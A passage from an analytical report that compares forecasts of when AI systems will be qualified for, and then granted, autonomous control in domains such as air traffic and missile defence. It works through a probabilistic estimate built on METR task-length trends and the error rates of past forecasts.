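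| Who | What | Stage | Date | Method | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Hanlon | Pace of change in 39 technologies | Not specified | By 2040 | Physics, research literature, expert advice | Armed forces exploit the technology |
| NATO Science and Technology Organization | Six broad trends, including AI | Qualified system at most | By 2045, with no year for a coordinating system | Expert survey and open sources | Not specified |
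| Golden Dome, first stage | Defence against limited attacks | In use; human approval unclear | Summer 2028 | Programme plan | Existing equipment works together |
| Golden Dome, second stage | Full layered defence | In use; human approval unclear | 2035 | Programme plan | New weapons work and Congress pays |
| FAA, phase 1 | Radios, radars and other equipment | In use, but not a coordinating system | December 2028 | Programme plan | Suppliers deliver |
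| FAA, phase 2 | Tracking and traffic automation | Probably use with human approval | None | None yet | About $10.2 billion |
| AI Futures Project | AI that replaces programmers | Methods only | March 2027 in the scenario; around 2030 in the later model, then earlier | Trends plus feedback from AI research | Development continues |
| Metaculus | General AI, weak and strong versions | Laboratory demonstration | Late 2020s and early 2030s | Combined individual forecasts | None |

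### Why the dates are decades apart

Wording alone can shift a forecast by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. An occupation is largely a set of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. The researchers may have pictured a computer program when answering the first question and a world without jobs when answering the second.

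The near dates depend most on assumptions about how much AI will speed up its own development. If AI does much of the work of improving AI, it can go from programming well to outperforming people at everything in a few years. This feedback more than halved the wait in Tom Davidson's simulation. A forecaster who expects experiments, chips or electricity to hold research back will get a much later date from the same evidence about current systems.

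For delegated control, the largest gap comes from delay. The general AI forecasts predict only when the methods will exist, which amounts to setting D to zero. Adding the two weeks Ukraine takes to approve a drone would hardly change a forecast of 2030, but adding the 16 years THAAD took from contract to first fielding would move it to 2046.

### A worked correction

A date borrowed from another forecast becomes more useful once the details it lacks are added, for example when forecasting software that resolves conflicts between aircraft at cruising altitude across the United States.

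1. **Software.** METR's trend reaches tasks of one working month, at a 50% success rate, between July 2027 and May 2028. Moving to 99.9% adds between three and nine years, depending on the doubling time and the failure model. The four combinations give 2030, 2032, 2033 and 2037, so 2033 is a reasonable middle value.
2. **Hardware.** The FAA's plan says 2028. The Advanced Automation System was about three years late at its last estimate, and the same slip would give 2031. This is earlier than the software date, so it doesn't change the middle estimate.
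3. **Delay.** Building and testing the full system takes perhaps five years, and getting permission for it to act alone perhaps another ten.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reliable enough | 2030 | 2033 | 2037 |
| Hardware installed | 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Building and testing | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Qualified system | 2033 | 2038 | 2047 |
| Permission | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
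| Delegated control | 2038 | 2048 | 2067 |

The next step is to widen these dates by the errors that past forecasters made. Let M be the middle estimate of the wait, which is 12 years for a qualified system and 22 for delegated control, counting from the end of 2026. Suppose the real wait is

T = M × e^(0.6Z)

where Z is a random number from the standard bell curve. With a spread of 0.6, the real wait has a 39% chance of falling within 30% of the estimate. That matches the success rate of 38–39% that Fye's team found for forecasts of up to ten years. The range from 2033 to 2047 for a qualified system looks generous, since everything has to go well or badly to reach either end. Yet with errors of this size, more than a third of outcomes would fall outside it.

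Some systems never arrive at all. Allowing a 10% chance that nobody ever qualifies this one, and a 20% chance that nobody ever lets it act alone, gives these probabilities, rounded to the nearest 5%:

| By the end of | Qualified system | Delegated control |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 30% | 5% |
| 2040 | 55% | 20% |
| 2050 | 80% | 45% |
| 2060 | 85% | 60% |

Only the METR doubling times and the 38–39% are measurements. The hardware slip, both delays and the chances of "never" are judgements, and others could reasonably make different ones. Treating a month of programming as comparable to directing aircraft is also a judgement, and probably the weakest step, because nobody has measured how the two compare.

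Choosing which past error to use is also a judgement. Both waits are longer than ten years, so the 14% success rate for long-range forecasts arguably fits better. Matching that rate requires a spread of about 1.75 instead of 0.6. The chance of delegated control by 2050 would hardly change, but the chance by 2030 would rise from almost nothing to 13%. That rise is hard to believe because the FAA has not set a date to start work on its new automation. The 14% rate also counts events that never happened as misses, which the calculation already allows for separately.

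Some assumptions affect the forecast more than others. If the software were ready in 2028 instead of 2033, the chance of delegated control by 2040 would rise only from 18% to 22%, because the hardware would still not be installed until 2031. If a crisis cut the wait for permission from ten years to one, the chance would rise to 44% without any improvement in the software.
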